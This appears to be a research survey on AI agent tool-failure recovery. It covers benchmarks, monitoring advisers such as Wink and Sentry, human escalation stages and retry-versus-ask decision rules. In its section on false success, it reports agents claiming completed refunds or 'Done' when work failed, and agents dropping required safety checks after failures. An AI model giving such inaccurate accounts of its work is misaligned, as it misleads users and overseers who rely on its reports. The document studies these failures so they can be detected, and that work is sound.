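An agent can't repair an implicit failure it doesn't notice. Even with the warning, agents recovered on average from only about 28% of implicit transient failures, compared with 81% of explicit ones. For permanent failures, the averages were about 18% for implicit failures and 38% for explicit ones. The difference is smaller because agents handled even explicit permanent failures badly.

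ToolMaze probably understates the problem because its wrong values were meant to be detectable by common sense alone. Examples include a negative price, a list of two items with a stated total of ten, and a confirmed booking without a booking number. The purchasing agent's mislabelled currency is harder to spot, since €200 is as plausible a price for an office chair as $200.

Agents sometimes notice a problem but still fail to recover from it. In one example, a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data, and the agent recognised the corruption but called the next tool anyway.

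#### When stopping is the right answer

In a quarter of ToolMaze's tasks, the tools form a single chain with no alternatives. If a tool in the chain fails permanently, the agent should stop and report which step failed and why.

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were much better at finding another tool than at accepting that none existed. When a direct substitute existed, Claude succeeded in 55% of runs and DeepSeek in 68%. When a tool failed permanently with an explicit error and had no substitute, they succeeded in only 6% and 5%. The warning raised these last two figures to 21% and 39%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 60% with it.

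The agent is right to stop because its remaining steps depend on one that was never completed. If the payment service has closed the company's account, the purchasing agent should not book the delivery, since the supplier has not been paid and may not send the chairs. ToolMaze scores this run as a success even though the manager still has no chairs, so a high success rate can include work that a person still has to finish.

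Agents also recover less often when the alternative is more complicated than one substitute tool. With the warning, DeepSeek's success rate after an explicit permanent failure was 75% when a direct substitute was available. It fell to 41% when the agent had to replace one chain of tools with another and to 32% in longer tasks with several such choices.

Increasing model size may not improve recovery quickly. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate about 18 percentage points higher on fault-free tasks, but a recovery rate only 5 points higher. These estimates are imprecise because there are only six models, and they come from several developers and differ in more than size.

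### What automatic correction adds

Some developers run a second program that watches the agent and offers advice when it gets stuck, which is still a form of automated fallback.

#### Wink: a test in production

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent. The researchers first sampled about 43,000 of the agent's runs, and language-model classifiers found at least one problem in 29.2% of them. The most common was failing to follow instructions, at 16.0%, followed by tool call failures, at 14.0%.

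In this study, a tool call failure means the agent repeatedly sent faulty requests or ignored the resulting errors. A single failed call that the agent promptly corrected would not count, so the 14.0% is closer to the rate at which agents failed to recover. Using a newer model did not clearly help, since the rate was about 11% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and loops were more common with Opus (3.6%) than with Sonnet (2.2%).

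Wink sends the agent's record to a language model at regular intervals, without making the agent wait. If the language model finds a problem, Wink adds the model's advice to the agent's conversation, where the developer does not see it. For example, if an agent keeps reading a file that has not changed, the advice is to use the contents already in its record.

In runs where Wink intervened once, the agent recovered 90.9% of the time. The rate for tool call failures was 91.6%. A language model judged recovery by checking whether the same problem returned within the next 15 steps and whether the agent made progress.

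The 90.9% recovery rate for runs with one intervention probably overstates how well Wink works. If an agent kept misbehaving, Wink would often intervene again, and the run would then count in a separate group with a recovery rate of about 80%. The 90.9% therefore leaves out many of the hard cases. It also has no comparison group, and some of these agents would have recovered without Wink, just as the agents in ReInBench did.

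Nanda and colleagues also ran a 15-day controlled test, with Wink on for half of the live traffic and off for the other half. Wink significantly reduced tool call failures, the amount of text the models processed per session and interventions by engineers. This is stronger evidence than the recovery rate because it compares real work done with and without Wink over the same period. However, fewer interventions are an improvement only if the code is at least as good, since engineers may also intervene less when mistakes are harder to see.

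#### Sentry: the same run with and without help

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system, Sentry, by splitting runs in two. Sentry first checks whether the agent's next action has a valid format, and if not, prompts the agent to correct it. It then looks for loops and unsupported reasoning in the last five steps. When it finds a problem, it retrieves up to five lessons from a collection of earlier recoveries and uses them to advise the agent. Ten steps later, it checks whether the problem has gone away, and if so, adds a new lesson to the collection.

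The researchers took 200 points at which Sentry was about to give advice and continued each run twice from the same state, once with the advice and once without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 33.5% of cases without the advice and 60.5% with it. The advised run's final score was better in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25.

The advice improved results, but it changed them less often than one might expect from the recovery rates. About half of the pairs ended with the same score, and in one pair in eight the copy with advice did worse. Some of those losses may be due to chance, because a language model can act differently each time it continues from the same point. Sentry itself judged the recoveries in both copies, and in a separate check its recovery judgements agreed with those of human reviewers 81.8% of the time.

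Ji and colleagues also compared Sentry with Wink on four benchmarks. WebShop and Mind2Web Replay involve websites, AppWorld simulates personal apps, and SWE-bench Lite consists of software problems.

| Benchmark and measure | Agent alone | With Wink | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| AppWorld, checks passed | 26% | 28% | 39% |
| SWE-bench Lite, problems solved | 20% | 18% | 30% |
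| Mind2Web Replay, steps completed | 42% | 37% | 74% |

Wink helped on two benchmarks and did slightly worse than no help on the others. This does not contradict Meta's result, because Ji and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, Sentry, and the agents and advisers in this comparison ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that may give poor advice. The researchers tested Sentry on only one other model, GPT-OSS-120B, so its effect on leading commercial models is unknown.

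Unnecessary advice can do harm. When the researchers removed the check for whether the agent needed help, the WebShop reward fell to 0.14, lower than with no help at all. They give an example from AgentGuard, another monitoring system, which warned an agent whenever a web page stopped changing. In one shopping task, the warning broke a useless search loop. In another, the agent correctly selected product options, but the warning appeared because this did not change the page. The agent then left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

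Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the agent alone. With Sentry, runs were about 32 seconds shorter on SWE-bench Lite, probably because the agent spent less time in loops, but 46 seconds longer on Mind2Web Replay.

### When a recovery only looks successful

An agent may report success even though its repair failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing agents' final messages with the state of the database. In one case, an airline agent told a customer it had changed the reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of either.

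Most of the data came from 9,876 customer service runs with simulated customers and eight recent models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 36% of these failures and admitted failure in 44%, and the rest were unclear. Advani labeled the messages by their wording, and human review of 200 matched these labels 91.5% of the time.

Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false reports, but telecom was the only setting of this kind and may differ in other ways.

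False success was much rarer as a share of all runs, at about 6%. This makes it easy to overlook, because a manager who has received many accurate reports has little reason to check the next one.

The figure was higher in a second dataset. Agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed AppWorld runs in which they explicitly reported a result. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

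Advani counted every kind of failed task, including those where the agent never tried to recover, so the results can't show whether a broken tool makes false reports more likely. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested this more directly by taking away a tool the agent needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Because both changes happened together, the loss of the tool may account for only part of the increase. But the combination is realistic. For example, a purchasing agent that loses access to the payment service and learns that the accounts department will pay instead might report that it has made the purchase.

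An agent can pass its tests and still wrongly report success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository instead of the branch in the contributor's own copy that the requested pull request tracked.

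An agent can complete its task after a failure without having recovered safely. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found 50 runs in which agents dropped a required safety check after a failure, and the agents still completed the task in 39 of them.

Using another language model to review the run is not a reliable way to find false success. Advani tested five models as judges, with several prompts, and used AUROC to measure how well they separated false successes from real ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer service runs, even when given a full description of the correct outcome. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success, but false successes contain them too.

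A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, and it was thousands of times faster. But it needs examples from the same kind of work, and at 0.83 it still makes many mistakes. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to examine more closely.

These results also give reason to be cautious about recovery rates judged by a language model, such as Wink's. Wink's judge had an easier task, since it checked whether one known problem had returned. But Nanda and colleagues checked only tens of its decisions by hand, and about one in seven of the recoveries it reported in that sample was wrong.

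Checking the outside system is safer than relying on the agent's report. For the chairs, that means checking the supplier's order and, once any pending payment has settled, the bank account.

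## The stages of human intervention

When no automated fallback is left, or the agent cannot tell what its last call did, the agent has to involve a person. The person may only need to know about the problem, answer one question or renew an expired password, and the agent can then carry on without handing over the whole task.

The table lists six stages, from least to most human involvement. The list is a working one that combines features of several current designs.

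| Stage | When it begins | Who decides | What the agent may do meanwhile | If nobody answers | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agent has a safe response, but someone should know about the failure | The agent | Continue the task | Nothing changes | The agent never gives it up |
| Question with a default | The agent lacks one fact or preference | A person until the deadline, then the agent | Do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or keep looking for the answer | The agent applies the default | With the answer or at the deadline |
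| Approval | The agent has a repair to propose but may not carry it out alone | A person, for that one action | Prepare the action without taking it | The action doesn't happen, and the request goes to someone else | The person approves, rejects or changes the proposal |
| Repair by a person | The cause lies outside the agent's permissions | A person for the fault, the agent for the task | Save its state and pause the steps that depend on the repair | The agent stays paused, and the request goes to someone else | The person reports the repair and the agent checks it |
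| Takeover | The agent is unlikely to finish even with help | A person | Answer questions, but change nothing in outside systems | The task stays stopped until someone accepts it | Only if the person hands back a later step |
| Abandonment | Nobody can finish the task at an acceptable cost | The person who set the task | Undo earlier steps, where it has permission | The task stays stopped but open | It doesn't |

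Few failures need all six stages. If the supplier has closed down, for example, the agent can skip the approval and repair stages, because nobody at the company can reopen it.

### The payment timeout at each stage

If the payment service honours idempotency keys, the agent can retry the €6,000 payment with the original key after the timeout at step 12 and notify the manager, who doesn't have to reply. The notice is still useful because the manager may know something the agent doesn't, for example that the bank is blocking large payments that day. Without keys, a notice is not enough, because the retry may have sent a second payment by the time the manager reads it.

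The agent could instead ask the manager whether the €6,000 has left the account. Oracle, which sells software for building workflow agents, advises developers to keep such questions narrow. If two suppliers share a name, the agent should give both supplier numbers and ask which one to use, rather than reporting that it could not process the request.

The agent can keep working while it waits for a person to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent with a pending question can continue independent work or keep searching for the answer. If the search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. In this model, having more independent work can make it worthwhile to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. The purchasing agent could likewise draft the delivery booking without sending it, and withdraw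 its question if the payment appears in the record. If the payment doesn't appear, the agent still wouldn't know whether it went through. The model assumes that people always answer correctly, but the manager might not.

If the payment's outcome is still unknown an hour later, the agent might propose cancelling the first request and sending a new payment only after the service confirms the cancellation. The manager can approve, reject or change this proposal. A vaguer proposal, such as "pay again", would be dangerous even with approval, because the first payment could go through while the proposal is waiting for the manager.

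Sometimes the manager can't find out what happened but somebody else can. The company's finance department could call the payment provider, which may be able to find the request in its queue and confirm or cancel it. The agent keeps the task and continues once it learns the outcome. The main danger at this stage is that someone fixes the problem without telling the agent how. If the finance department pays the supplier by bank transfer and tells the agent only that the problem is fixed, the agent may resume at step 12 and pay again.

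In a takeover, the finance department settles the payment, books the delivery and updates the accounts itself. The agent must then lose its ability to act as well as its responsibility. If the harness still has an automatic retry scheduled, it could pay the supplier at the same time as an accountant does. Sending the work to someone doesn't mean they have accepted it, so the manager should remain responsible until a person does.

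The manager may eventually decide the chairs are not worth more effort, perhaps because the stock reservation has lapsed. The agent can then cancel the purchase order. But the payment could still go through later, so someone has to watch the account until the request fails or the supplier refunds the money.

### When silence can trigger a default

A time limit keeps a task from stalling when no one is available to respond, but the agent needs to know what to do when the time runs out. For some actions, it can safely go ahead without a reply.

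Suppose the stock reservation for the chairs expires at 5 p.m., and the supplier offers a one-day extension that customers can cancel for free. At 3 p.m. the agent asks the manager whether to extend the reservation and explains that it will do so at 4.30 p.m. unless the manager objects. If the manager doesn't read the message until the next morning, waiting for an answer would have lost the chairs, whereas the agent can still cancel the extension for free if the manager disagrees.

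Suppose the agent asks the manager whether the €6,000 payment went through and plans to pay again at 4.30 if it hears nothing. The manager's silence doesn't show whether the payment went through. If there is an even chance that the first payment has gone through or eventually will, then paying again creates an even chance that the company pays €12,000 in total. The company may recover the extra €6,000, but only if somebody notices the mistake and the supplier agrees to refund it. The safe default is therefore to hold the second payment and ask someone else.

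If no one answers, an agent can take a default action as long as someone can reverse it cheaply and will hear about it in time. Whether an action meets these conditions can change during a task. For example, an agent should no longer extend a reservation without an answer once the free cancellation period ends.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Planning in advance who decides, and for how long, is older than language models. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, called such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It consists of actions that give a decision to a person or another agent, usually with a time limit, and actions that change the arrangements around the decision to allow more time for it.

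In their notation, H(5)A means a human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for an action that allows more time, such as postponing a meeting. HDA means asking the human, postponing the meeting if no answer comes, and then letting the agent decide.

#### Asking whether someone will be late

The researchers developed these strategies for Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California that gave each user an agent called Friday. One of Friday's jobs was to tell the other participants in a meeting whether its user would arrive on time. An agent could get a more reliable answer by asking its user, but users didn't always respond.

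The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to ask them for a decision. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent followed a rule it had learned and postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

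The researchers' mathematical model explains why the fixed limit worked badly. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant over time, the value of asking for up to T minutes and then letting the agent decide is

value of H(T)A = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of an answer after t minutes, and S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the values of a decision by the human and by the agent, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting t minutes. The integral covers answers that arrive by time T, and the rest of the formula covers the case where none arrives.

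Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. They assumed that a user who had not yet answered was equally likely to do so in any given minute, so the chance of an answer within five minutes would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, at a desk and 1 − e^(−5/60), or 8%, on a handheld.

For some decisions, the researchers assumed that the user's judgement was worth about ten times as much as the agent's. If Q_H is 10, Q_A is 1 and we ignore the cost of waiting, H(5)A is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 1 = 6.7 when the user is at a desk. When the user is out with a handheld, it is worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.7, because the user rarely responds within five minutes and the agent makes most of the decisions.

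The researchers' own calculations include the cost of waiting. The table shows some of their scores, which have no unit. Higher is better.

| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides at once (A) | Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then agent decides (HA) | Ask, postpone, then agent decides (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
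| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Waiting indefinitely scores so badly because the harm from keeping colleagues waiting is assumed to grow exponentially in the model. Postponing the meeting makes almost no difference when the user is in the office, since an answer will probably come soon. When the user is away, postponing makes the result worse, because it inconveniences everyone and probably still brings no answer. Postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low.

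#### What happened in daily use

The researchers replaced the first version with one based on a Markov decision process, a method that chooses each action by weighing the good and bad outcomes that could follow. In one of the resulting plans, Friday asks the user about the meeting and waits. If there is still no answer, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority rather than cancelling it, which would do far more harm. The researchers also prevented long series of small delays by setting the penalty for a fourth postponement so high that Friday would never choose it.

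Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes without human input. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

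This is encouraging evidence from months of real use, but the developers were among the users and had no comparison group. Some users adapted to the system by coming to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Users could also restrict their agents, for example by blocking them from moving meetings to lunchtime.

A simple plan was enough for the auctions Friday ran to choose who would present at research meetings, where conditions varied little from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that followed HA. When they tested this code on records of past auctions, it closed them within a few hours of when the full method had.

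#### A strategy for the payment

The same model suggests a different plan for the chairs. Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that has asked a person for a decision should leave it with them indefinitely if the cost of waiting does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant. A supplier waiting for payment fits these conditions better than a room full of waiting colleagues. The exception is the stock reservation, whose expiry would cause a sudden loss.

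The agent could therefore give the manager an hour, extend the reservation to allow more time and then ask the finance department. With M for the manager and F for the finance department, this is M(60)DF. Most of Friday's strategies ended with the agent deciding, but this one leaves the final decision to a person because a mistake could cost €6,000.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models of this kind must now allow for uncertainty about tool outcomes, reversibility, permissions and human availability. Friday's model already dealt with availability in detail. But it assumed that a postponement took effect immediately, whereas it is uncertain whether the purchasing agent's payment has gone through.

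### Current designs

#### Amazon's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by risk and reversibility. The agent takes "autonomous" actions, which are low-risk and reversible, without involving anyone. It also goes ahead with "notify" actions, which are medium-risk, but notifies an operator. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit consent. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in the software between the agent and its tools, so the agent cannot bypass them. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

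The tiers classify actions, not failures, so the €6,000 payment would probably need approval even if nothing went wrong. It seems reasonable to treat the manager's approval as permission for one payment. A retry with the original key is covered, but a request with a new key should need new approval.

Companies can already use this design because AWS sells software that enforces such rules. Its coding tool, Kiro, has a supervised mode in which a person reviews each action before it takes effect and an autopilot mode in which the agent works alone. AWS's guidance includes no figures on how well tiered oversight works.

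Oracle's guidance distinguishes between the people an agent might call on. The agent asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request, asks an approver to authorise a transaction above a financial limit, and tells an administrator about an expired credential. Oracle also recommends involving people immediately after the step that causes the doubt. The purchasing agent should therefore ask about the payment at step 12, before booking a delivery that depends on that payment.

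#### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for exchanges between people and agents during a task. They argue that existing standards leave a gap because neither MCP, which connects agents to tools, nor A2A, which connects agents to one another, defines how a person approves, changes or takes over an agent's work.

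In CHAP, a question to a person comes with a list of possible answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, an agent asks a company's human resources team whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "case by case" (the default). If nobody replies by the deadline, the agent uses the default, so it doesn't promise anything the company might have to take back.

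Shahid and colleagues also suggest using these questions to decide whether to refund or replace an item, or which order to cancel when a request is ambiguous. The default needs more care in these cases. For example, if the customer has two orders and nobody answers the question, the safe default is to cancel neither.

An agent can also abstain from a decision and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a lack of authority. The software then refers the decision to a person. It logs abstentions separately from timeouts so that readers can tell a deliberate refusal from a failure. To hand off a task, one participant proposes the transfer with a summary of the work, and the software reassigns the task once the other participant accepts. People can also pause, resume, cancel or roll back work. A rollback adds a correction to the log without erasing earlier entries, such as the record of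 a payment.

Brightbeam AI, the company behind CHAP, published version 0.2 as a public draft in June 2026, with two working implementations. Shahid and colleagues consider it ready for early pilots but not yet a stable standard, and they list testing in real workplaces as future work. The protocol also can't prevent someone from approving a proposal without reading it.

### Takeover in practice: Meta's human callers

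For years, companies have used people to finish AI agents' work. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes Google's Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants to make reservations and called on a human operator when it could not complete a task. In 2019, Google said that people started about a quarter of Duplex's calls and had to intervene in 15% of those that the AI started. People therefore took part in about 36% of calls. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent introduced in 2025, could instead return control to the user when it got stuck.

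In September 2026, Meta tested human callers for Muse, its personal AI agent. Muse can phone American businesses to book a haircut, check whether an item is in stock or ask for a quote. Shivam reports that one Meta employee asked Muse to call his insurance company, which repeatedly hung up when it realised the caller was an AI. A human caller might solve this problem, which retrying the call would not.

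Meta turned on the feature, which it called a "human concierge", for half of its employees. CNA's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal company posts, quotes the announcement that Muse could hand a request to a trained agent "who places the call and works it through." So the contractor made the call instead of joining one that Muse had already begun.

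The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that a vice-president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs wrote in an internal post that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. She described the rate for AI calls as "lower" without giving a figure, so it is unclear how much the human callers added. The figures come from an executive's summary of internal tests, not a published study, and would depend on which calls the contractors handled and what Meta counted as a success.

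Some employees objected that contractors might hear sensitive information that users meant only for the software. One wrote that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". Another had asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill and learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, also quotes a concern that the test could suggest Meta's "AI is not good enough so they still need humans".

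The vice-president acknowledged that starting the test without proper disclosure had been "a miss" and said Meta had temporarily withdrawn the feature. A company spokesperson described employees' response as "overwhelmingly positive" and said Meta would release it only when it was ready and with proper disclosures.

Human callers may well complete more calls, but a takeover also lets another person see the user's information. Someone who lets an AI agent discuss an insurance claim has not necessarily agreed to share the details with a contractor. Before users give the agent a task, they should therefore know that a person may take over and be able to refuse the takeover.

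## When to stop retrying and ask

A retry usually costs a few cents, while asking a person for help takes up their time and often delays the work. But a retry may be hopeless or do harm. Two rules can help an agent weigh these factors. The first determines whether the agent is sure enough of a decision to act on it without asking, and the second determines how many times it should retry a failed call before it asks.

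### When to act without asking

Suppose an agent estimates that its decision is right with probability r. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − r) × E, where E is the cost of an error. If it asks a person who always knows the answer, the cost is H, the value of the person's time. Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − r) × E ≤ H, which rearranges to

r ≥ 1 − H/E

Whether the agent should act or ask depends on how sure it is and how many times worse an error would be than asking. If an error is four times as bad, the agent should act when it is at least 75% sure, and if it is 50 times as bad, the agent needs to be 98% sure. If an error is less bad than asking, the agent should never ask.

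For the chairs, suppose that asking the manager costs €15 and that a duplicate payment would lose €6,000. The threshold is then 1 − 15/6,000, or 99.75%. Without an idempotency key, the agent should pay again only if it is at least 99.75% sure that the first payment failed and will not go through later, and an empty payment record can't make it that sure. But if the agent is choosing between two delivery slots and a bad choice costs €20, the threshold is 25%, so the agent should pick the slot that is more likely to be right.

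An agent should ask when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the agent's estimates are calibrated, meaning that decisions it rates at 80% turn out right 80% of the time. They also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost. Suppose an error costs four times as much as asking, so the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If it overrates its chances by ten percentage points, it will act on some decisions that are only 65% likely to be right, where the expected cost of acting is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times the cost of asking. An agent that underrates itself wastes the person's time on decisions it could have made alone. Real models behave as if they had very different thresholds, so a developer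 can't assume that a model follows this rule.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This way of reasoning predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, an assistant for Outlook from Microsoft Research. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

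Horvitz assigns a value to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. If the user wants the service with probability p, the expected value of acting is

p × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when unwanted)

Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form. The software chooses whichever option has the highest expected value. The values in this table are invented.

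| Option | User wants the service | User doesn't want it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

With these values, the software should do nothing if p is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 89%, and act if it is above 89%. If the software couldn't ask, it would have to start acting at 62.5%, where it would be wrong more than a third of the time. Asking is most useful in the middle of the range, where acting and doing nothing are both risky.

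The rule r ≥ 1 − H/E is a special case of Horvitz's boundary between asking and acting. It assumes that a correct action causes no loss and that asking causes the same loss whatever the answer. It also leaves out the option of doing nothing. That is reasonable for a step the agent has to complete, such as paying for the chairs, but doing nothing may be the best choice for an optional step, such as sending a delivery reminder.

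The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants help before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so LookOut should act at a lower probability. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. LookOut also waited before offering help, because users needed time to read a message before they were ready to schedule, and long messages took longer. Horvitz does not report testing whether the thresholds saved users time.

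LookOut had to deal with uncertainty about what its user wanted, whereas after a tool failure the uncertainty is often about whether the tool can still work. An agent can get more evidence about that by trying again.

### Why a failed attempt is evidence

Suppose there is a probability p that a fault is the kind retrying can fix. Each attempt works with probability a on that kind of fault and always fails on any other. The agent doesn't know which kind it has.

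After k failed attempts, there are two possible explanations. The fault may be one that retrying can't fix, which had probability 1 − p from the start. Or the fault may be recoverable and the agent was unlucky k times, which had probability p(1 − a)ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the fault is recoverable is now the second probability divided by the sum of the two. Multiplying by a gives the chance that the next attempt works:

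q(k) = p·a·(1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − p + p·(1 − a)ᵏ)

This formula comes from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues' study of several agents that share one person. The study uses it to describe repeated searches for a missing fact, but it applies equally to retries under the assumptions above.

If p = 0.55 and a = 0.7, retrying can fix 550 of 1,000 faults. The first attempt fixes 385, leaving 615 faults, of which 165 are recoverable. The second fixes about 116 more, leaving about 500, of which about 50 are recoverable. The 450 permanent faults remain after every round and make up a growing share of what is left, so the chance that the next attempt works falls from 38.5% to 18.8% and then to 6.9%.

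An agent that ignores this evidence will treat every attempt as having the same 38.5% chance of success. Because its estimate never changes, it never has a reason to stop, which is one possible explanation for over-persistence.

A failed retry is stronger evidence that a fault is permanent when a recoverable fault would probably have cleared. With a = 0.7, four failures reduce the chance that the fault is recoverable from 55% to 1%. With a = 0.2, they reduce it only to 33%, because four failures in a row would be common even for a recoverable fault. In the ToolMaze benchmark, transient faults always clear on the first retry, so a = 1 and one failed retry proves that the fault is permanent.

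### When another attempt is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of one attempt and H the cost of human help. One more attempt costs c and has a q(k) chance of making help unnecessary. The agent should therefore retry while

q(k) × H > c

and then ask.

This rule looks only one attempt ahead, which is optimal if the person always resolves the fault at the same cost. If the next attempt is worth its cost, trying once and then asking is better than asking now. In many problems, an attempt that isn't worth making by itself might lead to a better one, but here q(k) keeps falling, so if the next attempt isn't worth its cost, no later one is either. Any plan to make more attempts before asking would then end with an attempt that costs at least as much as it saves. The agent can drop that attempt, then the one before it, and so on until the plan is to ask now.

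The proof fails if a later attempt could have a better chance of working than an earlier one. Suppose a catalogue is restarting, so that an immediate retry has a 1% chance of working and a retry ten seconds later has a 50% chance. If a retry costs $0.20 and help costs $15, the first retry saves only $0.15 in help costs on average, so an agent following the rule would not make it. But making both retries before asking costs about $7.82 on average, compared with $15 for asking at once. With exponential backoff, it may therefore be better to treat a series of retries as one attempt.

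Repeated attempts can also get worse for a reason unrelated to the tool. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context and contaminate later ones. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with probability p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

For example, if p₀ is 60% and p₁ is 20%, the agent succeeds within four attempts 80% of the time. If each attempt had a fresh 60% chance, it would succeed 97% of the time. Contamination is another reason to stop early. Restarting with a clean record might help if the failed attempts are the problem, but it can't repair a permanent fault.

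### A worked comparison

The following figures are invented. Retrying can fix 55% of an agent's tool faults, and each attempt on such a fault works 70% of the time. An attempt costs $0.20 and human help costs $15. An unresolved fault costs $74 on average, because the agent carries on, causing a $200 loss 37% of the time and no harm otherwise.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance the fault is recoverable | Chance the next attempt works | Expected saving on human help |
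|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 38.5% | $5.78 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 18.8% | $2.82 |
| 2 | 9.9% | 6.9% | $1.04 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 2.2% | $0.34 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.7% | $0.10 |

The agent should make four attempts. After the fourth failure, a fifth attempt would cost $0.20 to save an average of $0.10.

The agent must then decide whether to ask for help or carry on alone. If a failure loses $200 and asking costs $15, carrying on is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 1 − 15/200, or 92.5%. Here it succeeds only 63% of the time, so the agent should ask.

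The agent makes 2.58 attempts per fault on average, because it often succeeds before the fourth, and these cost about $0.52. All four attempts fail 45.4% of the time. The average cost of a fault under each policy is therefore:

- **Four attempts, then carry on alone:** $0.52 + 0.454 × $74 = $34.15
- **Ask at once:** $15.00
- **Four attempts, then ask:** $0.52 + 0.454 × $15 = $7.33

If a task has 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of a fault, the task will have one fault on average. The costs per fault are therefore also the average costs per task, although 36% of tasks would have no fault and 26% would have two or more. Over 1,000 tasks, carrying on alone would cost about $34,150, asking at once $15,000, and retrying before asking $7,330. Retrying first would also cut requests for help from 1,000 to about 454.

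The calculation assumes that an unresolved fault does the same damage at every step. In practice, a wrong price at step 3 can spoil more of the work than one at step 18, so asking for help is probably more useful early in a task.

#### How precise the estimates must be

The best number of attempts depends on p, the probability that the fault is recoverable. With the same costs, the best number is one if p is 5%, three if p is 20% and six if p is 95%. An overload error should therefore get more retries than a permission error, for which p is probably close to zero. The first attempt is worth making if p is above about 2% and the attempt can do no harm.

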